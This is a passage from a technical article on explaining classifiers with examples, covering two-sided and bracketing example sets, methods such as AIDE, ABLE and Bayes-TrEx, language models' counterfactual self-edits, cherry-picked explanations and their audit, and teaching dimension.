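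These results are from 2019 and mostly concern random forests, which combine many decision trees. The researchers left high-dimensional data such as images for later work. Some models have no pockets, including logistic regression, whose boundary is a straight line like the lending model's.

An explainer that uses real training cases can easily meet this requirement, because every correctly classified training case is connected to itself. A misclassified case may not be connected to a correctly classified one, so requiring connectedness may exclude some of the model's errors.

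Whether to require connectedness depends on the reader. Laugel and colleagues argue that a physician would find an explanation useless, and possibly dangerous, if it had no basis in existing medical cases. An auditor, however, should want to see examples from pockets, because pockets are still part of the target model's behaviour. If a lender's classifier approves a strange combination of answers that no honest applicant would give, a fraudster might discover it, but the connectedness requirement would exclude that example from the explanation.

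### Diversity and outliers

An explainer can easily choose several examples that all show the same thing. In *AIDE*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) try to prevent this by selecting training cases according to their influence on a prediction. Influence is an estimate of how much removing a training case from the training data would change the model's error on the case being explained. Training cases with positive influence support the prediction, and those with negative influence oppose it.

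AIDE sorts training cases into four groups by whether their influence supports or opposes the prediction and whether their training label matches that of the case in question. If the user thinks the prediction is correct, AIDE shows both groups of supporting cases. For an ambiguous prediction, it shows supporting cases with the same label and opposing cases with a different one. For a wrong prediction, it shows all four groups. The labels come from the training data, so these are not strictly two-sided sets, which use the target model's labels.

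AIDE treats the groups and a minimum level of influence as hard constraints. Within each group, it chooses examples using a weighted score for influence, similarity to the case in question and diversity. Diversity is 1 minus the chosen examples' average similarity to each other. The researchers found that the exact weight for diversity made little difference as long as it wasn't zero.

Outliers, which are mislabelled or ambiguous training cases, can strongly affect where the boundary lies, so they may appear in the explanation of almost any prediction. AIDE takes similarity into account, so it tends to show only those outliers that resemble the case being explained. Another method, RelatIF, tries to exclude outliers by penalising cases that influence many predictions.

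To compare the methods, Nematov and colleagues added three labelling rules to a collection of text messages labelled as spam or legitimate. One rule, for example, was that French messages are spam. Of the messages each rule applied to, about four-fifths followed it and the rest broke it. A good explanation for a new message covered by a rule would include both kinds, since the rule-breakers show that the training labels were inconsistent. The table gives the proportion of rule-followers among the supporting examples, then the proportion of rule-breakers among the opposing ones.

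| Messages covered by the rule | AIDE | Influence alone | RelatIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French messages | 0.99 / 0.90 | 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.59 / 0.25 |
| Short messages with a question mark | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.52 / 0.74 | 0.22 / 0.10 |
| Messages with four digits in a row | 0.90 / 0.87 | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.31 / 0.15 |

RelatIF left out most of the rule-breakers because it treated them as outliers. This is good evidence against removing outliers automatically, and Nematov draws the same conclusion in *Intent-Aware Example-Based Explainability* (2024). The evidence for diversity is weaker because AIDE did much better than influence alone on only one of the three rules, and the researchers didn't test how much of that improvement came from diversity.

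They also asked 33 volunteers to rate AIDE's explanations. All said that the contrast between groups improved their understanding. For correct predictions, 93% to 100% found the supporting examples with the same label helpful, but only 67% to 75% found those with a different label helpful. The study measured opinions and had no comparison method, so it can't show whether contrast helped anyone predict the model's output. Nematov later reported that all users found the explanations relevant to their purpose, but the original figures were 100% of advanced users and 73% of intermediate ones.

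### Errors and set size

Including the model's errors shows readers that it can be wrong, and perhaps what kind of case confuses it. In one case from AIDE, a classifier labelled a photograph of a fish as a dog. People appeared in the supporting and opposing examples, which suggested that the classifier associated people with dogs. The researchers then checked other misclassified photographs of fish and found people in those too.

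But including errors among the examples misrepresents the classifier's accuracy, just as showing equal numbers from each side misrepresents the base rates. In the pneumothorax study, two of the four examples in each set were errors. If a classifier is wrong 5% of the time, such a set shows errors at ten times their actual rate. An explainer should therefore state the accuracy as well as the base rate.

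A limit on set size makes an explanation easier to take in, but leaves less room for the other constraints. A set of two that must include both classes has only one example of each, so it can't show variety within a class. A set of four is full once it includes one correctly classified and one misclassified example from each side. Yang, Folke and Shafto suggest that experts can handle more complex explanations in their own field, possibly because they group information more efficiently. A radiologist might therefore cope with a larger set of x-rays than a patient.

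### Constraints that flatter the model

Every constraint hides something, so an explainer could choose constraints that hide what they don't want readers to see. Hinns and colleagues study this problem for counterfactuals. They call an explanation cherry-picked if a stated procedure can produce another one that ranks higher on a stated measure.

In one hypothetical example, a lender rejects a woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job. The counterfactual that changes the fewest features raises her income by €3,000 and changes her gender to male. The lender doesn't want to reveal that gender affects its decision, so it looks for another measure. If it rescales the features and measures distance, the best counterfactual gives her €1,000 more, a permanent job and one more year of age. Its distance is 1.025, just below the 1.044 of the counterfactual that changes her gender. Both measures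 are standard, but the lender chose the second one after seeing the results.

A two-sided set can also hide gender's effect on the decision. If the lender pairs the rejected woman only with approved women, the examples can still satisfy every constraint discussed so far.

Auditors may have trouble noticing that the examples were constrained. Hinns and colleagues simulated a provider that claimed to choose explanations with the fewest changes but secretly avoided changes to sex, relationship and marital status. An auditor who checked the first ten cases would have found nothing wrong, but eight of the first 100 revealed the deception. When the researchers varied the random seeds, which are the starting numbers for a program's random choices, the restricted explanations changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted ones in 25 of 100 comparisons. An auditor who didn't know the seeds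 could easily mistake the concealment for ordinary variation.

One safeguard is to publish the full selection rule, including the seeds, the distance measure, the tie-breaking method and the amount of computation. An auditor can then check that rerunning the rule produces the same explanation. But the provider may have tried many rules and published the one that gave the most flattering result. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend shared standards for each industry, so that a bank, for example, can't choose its own measure.

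Auditors can also check a provider's claim about its type of model. Suppose a lender claims to use a linear classifier, but its examples show that at low incomes it rejected a woman and approved a man, while at high incomes it approved a woman and rejected a man. If gender and income are the only features, no linear classifier could give all four labels, so the lender's claim must be false.

Random draws offer some protection if the provider doesn't control them. Publishing a seed isn't enough, because the provider could try many in private first. It would be safer for an auditor to choose the seed after the provider publishes its selection rule. If one set in ten would reveal that gender matters, each reader has only a 10% chance of seeing such a set. But if 30 readers compare their explanations, there is a 96% chance that at least one has seen one.

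Random draws can expose a problem only if the candidate pool contains the sets of examples that reveal it. A lender could exclude every pair that differs in gender and claim to be respecting a protected characteristic, and no random draw would then expose gender discrimination. Auditors should therefore examine what the pool excludes and, if they can query the target model, test some of the excluded examples themselves.

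## How are examples close to the boundary found or generated?

Few real cases lie close to a decision boundary. In *Bayes-TrEx*, Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021) searched for borderline cases among 10,000 test images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They counted an image as borderline if a neural network gave each of two digits a probability between 40% and 60%. They found only 12. In Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, they found 162 out of 10,000. Anyone who wants a pair of examples close to the boundary, one on each side, will therefore often have to generate at least one of them.

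### Searching the data and halving the gap

The simplest procedure needs a case, a collection of other inputs and a way to measure distance. The explainer runs the target model on the collection and picks the input closest to the case among those with the opposite label. The explainer then tests the midpoint between the two and uses it to replace whichever end has the same label, so the two ends always have opposite labels and the gap between them halves with every test.

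Suppose the lending model, which approves anyone for whom x1 + 2·x2 exceeds 13, has rejected an applicant at (4,1). The nearest approved applicant in the lender's records is at (4,9), 8 away. The midpoint, (4,5), scores 14, so it replaces the approved applicant. The next midpoint, (4,3), scores 10, so it replaces the rejected one. A third test narrows the pair to (4,4) and (4,5). After ten tests, the gap is 8/1,024, or about 0.008. The rejected applicant then has savings of 4.500 thousand, and the approved applicant has 4.508 thousand.

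Searching past applications for a pair with different labels, then repeatedly halving the gap between them, takes very little computation. With a thousand past applications, the explainer needs a thousand labels, which the lender may already have on file, and a thousand distance calculations. Each halving adds one query to the model, no matter how many features the model uses. The explainer may want to stop early, while a reader can still tell the two examples apart.

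The pair shows where one line crosses the boundary, but this may not be the boundary point closest to the case. In the example, the crossing is 3.5 from the rejected applicant, and the nearest point on the boundary is 3.13 away. But if the nearest approved applicant had been at (12,1), which is also 8 away, the search would have ended near (11,1), at a distance of 7. A reader would think the applicant needed seven more years in the job, when 3,500 more in savings would have been enough.

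If the boundary bends, the line may also cross it several times. Suppose the label switches at distances 1, 2 and 7 along a line of length 8. The first two midpoints, at 4 and 6, have the same label as the case, so the search converges on the crossing at 7. It misses the crossing at 1, which is much closer to the case, and the result alone doesn't show that it was missed.

A midpoint may also be an unrealistic input. A house can't have two and a half bedrooms, and the average of two x-rays shows two overlapping ribcages. With whole-number features the explainer can stop at neighbouring values, but images need a different way of moving from one example to the other.

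To show the boundary as a whole, not just around one case, an explainer can start from prototypes, the typical members of each class. Pairing each prototype with one from the opposite class and repeatedly halving the gap between them shows the reader what typical members look like and where the label switches. This switch point may still be far from any case the reader cares about.

### Perturbing a case until its label flips

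ABLE, the method by Khadka and colleagues that the KDD data-mining conference accepted for 2026, generates bracketing pairs without any stored data. It needs the case and access to the target model's predicted probabilities. Three of its four versions also need the model's gradients, which describe how its output responds to a small change in each feature. The method has three steps:

1. It adds random noise to the case to create 150 neighbours. If the noise is longer than 0.2, measured on rescaled features, the method shrinks it to 0.2.
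2. For each neighbour, it searches for a small change that flips the label. Starting from the changed point, it then searches for a small change that flips the label back. The two resulting points form a bracketing pair.
3. It fits a logistic regression to all the pairs. This is the surrogate model, and its weights are the explanation.

An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an input that flips its label. The simplest of ABLE's four attacks is the fast gradient sign method, which changes every feature by the same amount, in whichever direction makes the current label less likely. If the label doesn't flip, ABLE increases the amount by 0.1 and tries again.

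For the applicant at (4,7), this attack would lower employment and savings together. If the amount starts at 0.1, the first 16 attempts fail. The 17th reaches (2.3,5.3), which scores 12.9, so the model rejects it. A single step of 0.1 in the other direction completes the pair with (2.4,5.4), which scores 13.2 and passes. ABLE repeats this for the neighbours and trains the surrogate model on all the pairs. The surrogate learns that a thousand in savings counts about twice as much as a year of employment.

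Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead of one, and an enhanced version of DeepFool estimates the shortest route to the boundary. The fourth method, HopSkipJump, uses only queries to the target model and refines its result by halving, as in the search between two stored cases. When there are more than two labels, ABLE aims the second attack at the original label, since it might otherwise end up in a third class.

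Khadka and colleagues compared ABLE with LIME and three of its variants on six public datasets (credit default, income, breast cancer, mushrooms, cars and forest cover). They trained three types of neural network on each dataset, which gave 18 configurations. They explained 100 random test cases per dataset and repeated everything with ten random seeds.

They measured fidelity, meaning how well the surrogate imitates the target model, on new points near the case. If f(x) is the target model's probability and g(x) is the surrogate's, the score is

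R² = 1 − Σ(f(x) − g(x))² / Σ(f(x) − f̄)²

where f̄ is the average of f(x) over those points. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. A version of ABLE had the best fidelity in 16 of the 18 configurations. The averages for its four versions ranged from 0.83 to 0.91, compared with 0.50 for LIME and 0.61 for the best of the other methods. In both exceptions, the target model was TabNet, a network designed for tables of data. Khadka and colleagues suggest that small changes that flip the label may be harder to find in such complex models.

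Taking the best of four versions slightly overstates ABLE's performance, because a user has to choose one in advance. But the version with projected gradient descent would have beaten all four competitors in 15 configurations by itself, so the result doesn't depend much on taking the best of the four.

A more serious problem is that Khadka and colleagues scored each method on points from its own neighbourhood. ABLE's points all lie within 0.2 of the case, and a simple model can imitate a complex one more easily over a small area. ABLE's fidelity fell when they widened the radius from 0.2 to 1, although only from 0.91 to 0.89 with 150 neighbours. The score also compares only probabilities around the case, so they have good evidence that ABLE's surrogates predict well there, but they did not directly measure how accurately the surrogates locate the boundary.

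The evidence on stability is weaker. To measure it, the researchers added a little noise to the case, produced a second explanation and compared the five most important features in each. The score was the number of features the two lists shared, divided by the number of distinct features across both. Two lists that share four features therefore score 4/6, or 0.67. ABLE had the highest stability in 12 configurations, but four of these were ties, including two on the car data. Those data have only six features, so any two lists of five must share at least four, and no method can score below 0.67.

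No version of ABLE had the best or joint best stability in more than ten configurations. Their average stability scores ranged from 0.90 to 0.93, compared with 0.90 for GLIME, a more stable variant of LIME. Bracketing pairs seem to improve fidelity far more than stability.

An explanation took 0.1 to 0.5 seconds with the fast gradient sign method, about the same as LIME for two of the three network types. The other attacks took 0.4 to 4.1 seconds. Khadka and colleagues say the fast version needs only 300 queries, two for each neighbour, while LIME typically uses 5,000 points. The 300-query figure holds only if every attack succeeds immediately, and the applicant at (4,7) needed 18 attempts to produce one pair.

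ABLE's pairs are also not always suitable to show people. The researchers converted categories into numbers before training the networks, so an attack can stop between two categories, at a point that describes no possible mushroom or car. Rounding to the nearest category might move the point back across the boundary. This matters less for ABLE itself, which shows the user only the surrogate's weights. An explainer who wants to show the pairs should round them first, recheck their labels and discard any pairs whose labels now match.

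### Sampling images with a chosen confidence

Bayes-TrEx starts from a chosen level of confidence instead of a case. For example, the explainer might ask for images to which the target model assigns equal probabilities of being a 1 or a 7. To keep the images realistic, the method needs a generator, a program that turns a short list of numbers into an image. The method then searches for lists whose images the target model classifies with the requested confidence.

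Let t be the list of requested confidences and f(x) the target model's confidences for image x. Ideally, the method would sample realistic images for which f(x) equals t exactly. Such images are so rare that a random search would almost never find one, and near misses would give it no guidance. Booth and colleagues therefore relax the requirement. They add random noise with standard deviation σ to each confidence, call the noisy values u, and sample images according to

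p(x | u = t) ∝ p(x) × p(u = t | x)

The first factor on the right is the probability that the generator produces the image. The second increases as the model's confidences get closer to the requested ones. With a smaller σ, the results match the request more closely but are harder to find. The researchers set σ to 0.05.

Suppose the requested confidences are 0.6 for one label and 0.4 for the other. If an image with exactly these confidences has a weight of 1, an equally realistic image with 0.55 and 0.45 has a weight of 0.37, and one with 0.5 for each has a weight of 0.02. The weight therefore rises as the search gets closer to the request, and the search rarely returns images far from it.

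For an even split between two labels, the researchers used two simpler conditions instead of specifying a confidence for all ten digits. The difference between the two labels' confidences should be near 0, and the lower one should be about 0.5 above the highest confidence for any other label.

The generators for digits and clothing took lists of five numbers as input. The search drew 2,000 samples of these lists using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a type of Markov chain Monte Carlo that uses gradients to choose its steps. Each step took 1.18 seconds on a GeForce 1080 graphics card, so one request for digits took about 39 minutes. The method is much slower than ABLE, but it produces a collection of images.

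When the method found images, they usually met the request. For images between 1 and 7, the model's average confidence was 0.49 for each digit, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.03. Booth and colleagues found borderline images for 38 of the 45 possible pairs of digits and 28 of the 45 pairs of clothing types. The test set had borderline images for only 10 of the digit pairs and 12 of the clothing pairs.

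An image with an even split lies almost exactly on the boundary, so its label could go either way and tells the reader little. To get examples from each side, the explainer can make two requests. Booth and colleagues did this for 8 and 9, although their aim was to show a gradual transition between the digits and not to build pairs:

| Requested confidence in 8 and 9 | Average confidence in 8 | Average confidence in 9 | Label |
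|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 8 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 9 |

The standard deviations were all about 0.04, so very few images should have landed on the wrong side of the boundary. Across the full range of requests, the lower loop of the 8 gradually shrank into the single stroke of a 9, which suggests that the model uses this loop to tell the two digits apart.

One image from each request makes a two-sided set, but not necessarily a bracketing pair. The two searches are independent, so one might return a narrow, slanted 8 and the other a wide, upright 9. The explainer can choose the two images whose lists of numbers are most similar. They can also repeatedly halve the gap between the lists and use the generator to produce an image at each midpoint. This avoids the overlapping shapes that come from averaging two images pixel by pixel.

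#### Where the sampling failed

Booth and colleagues found no image to which the model assigned equal probabilities of being a 0 and a 7. Their search may have missed such images, but it is also possible that the two classes don't border each other, which can happen when a model has more than two labels. As a 0 is gradually changed into a 7, the label might first change to another digit, and an explainer would then need examples of that digit too.

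The type of generator also mattered. The successful searches for borderline images used a variational autoencoder (VAE), which tends to produce blurry pictures. Searches rarely succeeded with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which produces sharper and more realistic images. Either the GAN made the search harder, or the target model was rarely unsure about realistic images.

To find out, the researchers trained a new classifier to split its confidence evenly between 0 and 1 for images of a 0, between 1 and 2 for images of a 1, and so on. With this classifier and the same GAN, the search succeeded for all ten pairs. They concluded that the original model was rarely uncertain about realistic images.

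The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion. The new classifier is undecided about almost every digit, so the search was almost certain to find borderline images. It may still have difficulty when those images form a thin strip between two large regions. Such images must exist if the generator and classifier both respond smoothly to small changes, because the label has to switch somewhere on the way from one digit to another. The experiment shows that the GAN doesn't completely prevent the search from finding borderline images, but it doesn't show how many the search missed.

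If the researchers are right, blurry examples show the boundary in a region where real inputs seldom fall, while the model classifies most realistic examples with high confidence. Realistic examples are probably more useful to someone who wants to know how the model classifies real digits, even though they locate the boundary less precisely.

The search also found no borderline images for a third dataset, CLEVR, which contains computer-drawn scenes of cubes, cylinders and spheres. The target model was right only about 60% of the time, so the researchers suspect it was overconfident.

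However, Booth and colleagues did get a clear pair from CLEVR with a different method. They removed spheres from the generator and requested scenes that the model was certain contained one sphere. In one scene, the model was 97.1% confident that there was a sphere. When the researchers deleted a small red cylinder, its confidence fell to 0.1%. The two scenes have opposite labels and differ only in that cylinder, so they show what the model mistook for a sphere, although neither scene is close to the boundary.

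#### Newer image generators

Diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image over many small steps, have since largely replaced VAEs and GANs for producing realistic images. An explainer can start with a real photograph and use the target model's gradients to guide these steps towards the opposite label. The original and the new photograph share much of the same scene, and both are far more detailed than small pictures of digits and clothing.

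A diffusion model typically starts from thousands of random numbers, while the generators in Bayes-TrEx started from only five. Booth and colleagues say that sampling from such large spaces is an open problem, so their procedure can't easily be applied to newer generators. Guided editing usually optimises for a confident prediction of the new label, so the edited image can end up well past the boundary. A generator that produces sharper images also can't help if the target model's predictions are confident for nearly all sharp images.

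### Asking a language model to edit a text

For text, an explainer can ask a language model to edit an example so that its label changes. Repeatedly halving the distance between two examples doesn't work here, because no sentence is halfway between a negative film review and a positive one. If the language model is also the classifier being explained, the edits test whether it can locate its own decision boundary.

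Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven language models on six datasets. Each model answered a question, tried to revise the question so that its answer would change, and then answered the revised version. Most models nearly always produced a revision, but on school maths problems, most gave the intended answer to their revised question less than 10% of the time. In one example, a Llama model had to change a problem so that the answer would be 25. The correct answer to its revised problem was 22, and the model answered 26.

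The results changed if the model could still see the earlier conversation when it answered the revised question. On the maths problems, this raised the success rate considerably, probably because the conversation contained the intended answer. An explainer should therefore check every edited text in a new conversation, because otherwise the label may reflect the request for an edit rather than the text.

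#### Do the edits land near the boundary?

An edit can flip the label and still land far from the boundary. Measuring how far requires knowing the smallest edit that flips the label. To find it, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, used three tasks with only two to four features each: predicting whether a person's income exceeds $50,000, whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient has heart disease. Each task had between 1,600 and 1,936 possible inputs. They wrote every input as a short text and recorded each model's prediction for it, which gave them the model's complete boundary.

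They then asked seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, to revise each input so that the model's own prediction would change. One version of the prompt let the models edit freely, while the other required the smallest change that would work and explained how to measure it. The measure averages the changes in all features, each as a fraction of that feature's range. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means every feature moved from one extreme to the other.

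The table averages the results over the seven models. "Overshoot" is how much larger a successful edit was than the smallest edit that would have flipped the label.

| Task | Free edits that flipped the label | Overshoot | Minimal edits that flipped the label | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

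When the models could edit freely, they made changes so large that the label was almost certain to flip. To raise a house's predicted price, o3 used the largest possible house (five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet) in 46% of cases. Such an example shows only that the model predicts high prices for very large houses, which readers would already expect.

When the models had to make the smallest possible change, they usually changed the input too little. The successful edits overshot by only 2% or 3% of the range, but this is partly because a small edit succeeds only if the input was already close to the boundary. No model found the smallest successful edit in more than 32% of cases on any task.

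Mayne and colleagues tested two simple explanations for the unreliable edits. They reworded the income question 50 times for one model to see whether the boundary moved with the wording, and 91.4% of the model's failed edits still failed under every wording. They also checked whether the models could calculate the distance measure. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, picked the closest of four inputs at least 98% of the time, yet their edits were no more reliable.

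The most likely cause is that the models didn't try to predict their own answers. The researchers read 30 of the reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 70B, one of the models, wrote while editing. It compared distances correctly but never checked whether an edit would change its own prediction. When they told it to make this check for at least five possible edits, its success rate rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the successful edits overshot slightly more.

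An explainer can still use a language model's edits despite these failures. A free edit almost always produces an example with the opposite label, and the explainer can then locate the boundary by testing smaller changes. If the edit changed only a house's size, from 1,000 to 10,000 square feet, five tests would be enough to find two sizes 500 square feet apart with opposite labels. With ordinary text, the explainer can restore the original words one at a time and keep each restoration that leaves the new label in place.

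#### Later results on ordinary text

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on ordinary text. They used film reviews and a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows how often the models' edits flipped their own predictions, averaged over three types of prompt.

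| Task | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Llama, 70 billion | Qwen, 1.5 billion | Qwen, 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 4% | 89% | 12% | 87% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 20% | 89% | 51% | 94% |

Across all ten models, each doubling in size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points. Some of this may be because the smallest models are weak classifiers. A model that classifies nearly every review as positive will rarely change its prediction, however good the edit is.

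Both studies asked for minimal changes but measured different things, so the larger models' seemingly much better results here can't be compared directly with those in the study by Mayne and colleagues. Kalyvas and colleagues compared each edit with the original text, not with the smallest edit that would have worked, so they couldn't detect overshooting. Words also allow larger jumps than numbers do. In the example in their prompts, a review that calls a film "dull, predictable" becomes one that calls it engaging and enjoyable. This flips the label, but the reader can't tell whether changing one word would have been enough.

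Kalyvas and colleagues also checked whether the edits fell on words that human annotators had marked as evidence for the label. For the largest models, only 50% to 59% did. Some of the other edits may have been unnecessary, or the models may have relied on words that people overlooked. Restoring the original words in those edits and checking the label again would show which.

With one type of prompt, the model first listed the words behind its prediction and then changed only those. These edits were usually smaller and matched the annotators' choices more often. The researchers say that this prompt made the edits less likely to flip the label, but its edits flipped the label more often than the plain prompt's in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and task. They flipped it less often for the two largest Qwen models on both tasks, so with a large model, a smaller edit that better matches annotators'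 choices isn't necessarily more likely to flip the label.

#### Training models to predict their own answers

If language models are bad at predicting their own answers because nobody trains them to do it, training might help. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) fine-tuned models to say how their answer would change without a cue in the prompt, such as a hint. The training answers come from the model before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning can change its behaviour. The paper reports that the model's explanations nevertheless follow its new behaviour.

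Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models on a wider range of edits. Their system, CHIVE, looks for surprising behaviour in a model's responses. A second language model then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause, and the system samples responses to each edited prompt. After training on the results, models were better at predicting whether an edit would change their behaviour, including for prompts from a source they hadn't trained on. The models answered yes or no about edits they were given, which is easier than writing an edit that just crosses the boundary.

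CHIVE also produces useful pairs without relying on self-prediction. In one case, the language model Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating model renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The two prompts differ only in those names, so the pair shows that the original names misled Gemma 3.

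An investigation like this costs about $1 to $2, and cheaper models can do it for less than a tenth of that. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with access to the target model can run an edited prompt instead of asking the model to predict the result. An explainer who needs a reliable pair should do the same and sample several responses to each prompt if the model's answers vary.

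## How much of a boundary can a few examples determine?

The answer depends on who chooses the examples and how the reader generalises from them. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, illustrate the effect of the choice with a single-threshold classifier. Suppose it labels numbers between 0 and 1 "no" below the threshold and "yes" above it. The examples can be random, the reader can request them, or a teacher who knows the threshold can pick them.

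A reader who sees ten random numbers between 0 and 1 with their labels knows that the threshold lies between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". Unless the threshold is near 0 or 1, this gap averages about 2/11, or 0.18. A reader who chooses which numbers to have labelled can halve the gap each time, as in the search between two loan applicants, and reduce it to about 0.001 after ten labels. Nobody who starts without knowing the threshold can guarantee a smaller gap, because ten yes-or-no answers have only 1,024 possible combinations.

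A teacher can do better with two examples. If the threshold is 0.637, they can show that 0.6369 gets a "no" and 0.6371 gets a "yes", which narrows the threshold to a range 0.0002 wide. Any threshold could produce one "no" and one "yes", so all the information comes from the teacher's choice of numbers.

Infinitely many thresholds fit between the two numbers, however close they are, so a reader who only rules out what the examples contradict can't determine that the threshold is exactly 0.637. The reader can determine it by also assuming that the threshold is halfway between the two examples.

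### Two ways to read the same pair of loans

The lending model rejects (2,3) and approves (4,7). Suppose a reader places the boundary midway between these applicants, at right angles to the line joining them. The second applicant has two more years of employment and four thousand more in savings than the first, so the reader's boundary has the form x1 + 2·x2 = c. It passes through the midpoint (3,5), so c is 3 + 10 = 13, and the reader has recovered the lender's exact boundary from two examples.

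This works because the two applicants are mirror images across the boundary. If the explainer had instead paired (2,3) with (8,4), whom the model also approves, the midpoint would be (5,3.5) and the difference between them would be six years of employment and one thousand in savings. The same reader would infer the boundary 6·x1 + x2 = 33.5, think a year of employment was worth six thousand in savings, and expect the model to reject (4,7).

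A reader who keeps every straight boundary that fits the examples avoids this mistake but learns very little. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the labels such a reader can be sure of. After seeing (2,3) and (4,7), the reader can be sure only about new applicants who lie on the line through both points but not between them. The model must reject (1,1), for example, and approve (5,9). Any other new applicant would be approved under some of the remaining boundaries and rejected under others.

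A third example helps considerably. If the reader also learns that the model approves (8,4), they can draw a line segment from (4,7) to (8,4). The model must approve every applicant that a straight line from (2,3) reaches after crossing this segment, including an applicant at (7,8).

Most people would probably assume more than a straight boundary. If a reader assumes that longer employment and larger savings never count against an applicant, the original pair also determines the model's decision in many other cases. The model must approve anyone with at least four years of employment and seven thousand in savings, and reject anyone with at most two years and three thousand.

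### Teaching dimension

The teaching dimension of a classifier is the size of the smallest set of labelled examples that leads a given learner to that classifier. The teaching dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest value among its members. In the earlier example with ten possible thresholds, from 0.5 to 9.5, the threshold 6.5 has a teaching dimension of 2, because {6 no, 7 yes} rules out all the others. The threshold 0.5 has a teaching dimension of 1, because {1 yes} is enough. No threshold needs more than two examples, so the family's teaching dimension is 2.

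Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, point out that the number of examples needed to teach a threshold becomes infinite if the threshold can be any real number and the learner keeps every threshold that fits the examples. They therefore studied learners that settle on a single boundary, such as logistic regression and the support vector machine (SVM), which looks for a boundary with a wide margin on both sides. They proved that two examples can teach either of these learners any flat boundary, however many features there are.

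We can check the SVM result with the loan applicants. Liu and Zhu's recipe uses one example on each side of the boundary, equally far from it and joined by a line at right angles to it. The applicants at (2,3) and (4,7) fit. However, training an SVM also penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and Zhu's formulas imply that two examples are enough only if they are at least √(2λ) apart.

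The two applicants are √20 (about 4.47) apart, so they work for any λ up to 10. If λ is 20, the SVM still learns that savings count twice as much as employment, but every cut-off from 8 to 18 is equally good under its training objective. The explainer can then choose two applicants who are farther apart, or show each applicant twice. For this type of learner, a pair that closely brackets the boundary can be worse than a pair that is farther apart.

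Liu and Zhu's figure of two examples is for teaching the boundary, which stays the same if the weights and offset are all doubled. Teaching the exact weights can take more. With λ at 1, teaching the SVM weights of exactly 1 and 2 would take five or six examples. A reader who only wants to predict labels doesn't need the exact weights.

Some families of rules have a small teaching dimension even for a learner that discards only the rules that the examples contradict. Cakmak and Thomaz describe how to teach a conjunction, a list of conditions that must all hold. Suppose a lender asks 20 yes-or-no questions and approves an application only if three particular questions have the right answers. The reader knows that the rule has this form, but not which questions matter.

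The teacher first shows an approved application, then another with the same three important answers and the other 17 reversed. This proves that those 17 don't matter. Three rejected applications, each with one of the three important answers reversed, show that all three matter. Five examples therefore identify the rule, although there are about a million possible applications. In general, if r of n questions matter, the teacher needs n + 1 or r + 2 examples, whichever is smaller.

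### Why a flat boundary takes d points

A reader who assumes only that the boundary is flat needs d known points on it to locate it, where d is the number of features. A flat boundary has d weights and an offset, but multiplying them all by the same nonzero number doesn't move it, so there are only d numbers to find. Each known point gives one equation. With two features, the points (3,5) and (5,4) determine the lender's line.

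With three features, three points determine a plane unless they lie on one line. If they do, the plane can still rotate around that line. Points with no such coincidences are said to be in general position.

A bracketing pair locates roughly one boundary point, so this reader needs about d pairs. That is practical for the lending model but not for images. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so even a flat boundary would take about 784 pairs. A 224 by 224-pixel colour photograph has 150,528 values and would take about that many pairs.

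A reader who thinks in terms of fewer features needs fewer pairs. The digit generator that Booth and colleagues used takes five numbers, so five pairs would determine a boundary that was flat in terms of those numbers. People almost certainly use far fewer features than there are pixels, but the explainer can't be sure which features they use or whether the boundary is even roughly flat in terms of them.

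Curved boundaries take more points. If the reader knows that the boundary follows a quadratic equation, it takes five points in general position to determine it when there are two features, and 308,504 when there are 784. If the reader knows nothing about the shape, no finite number of points is enough, because the boundary can bend between any two of them.

### Readers who copy the nearest example

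A nearest-neighbour reader gives each input the label of the most similar example. With one example from each class, this reader draws the same boundary as the reader who places it midway between the two. With more examples, each has a territory of inputs that are closer to it than to any other example. The reader's boundary consists of the borders between territories with opposite labels, so two examples with opposite labels determine part of it only if their territories touch.

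The explainer can drop any example whose territory borders only territories with the same label, because those territories would expand to cover it and every input there would keep its label. For instance, adding the approved applicant (5,9) to (2,3) and (4,7) doesn't change the boundary, because the territory of (4,7) separates the other two.

A correct example can also mislead this reader. If the explainer adds (8,4), an applicant at (6,2) is now closest to an approved example, so the reader expects an approval. But (6,2) scores only 10, so the model rejects the applicant. With just the original pair, the reader would have been right. Also adding the mirror image of (8,4), the rejected applicant (6.8,1.6), corrects this.

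One mirrored pair is enough for this reader to place a flat boundary exactly, and adding more mirrored pairs doesn't move it. A boundary that bends needs at least one pair for each flat stretch.

Cakmak and Thomaz suggest starting with the examples that are closest to an example of the opposite class. This is a good way to find close pairs, but it scores each example separately, so it can choose several from one stretch of the boundary and none from another.

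### What copying a model shows about explanations

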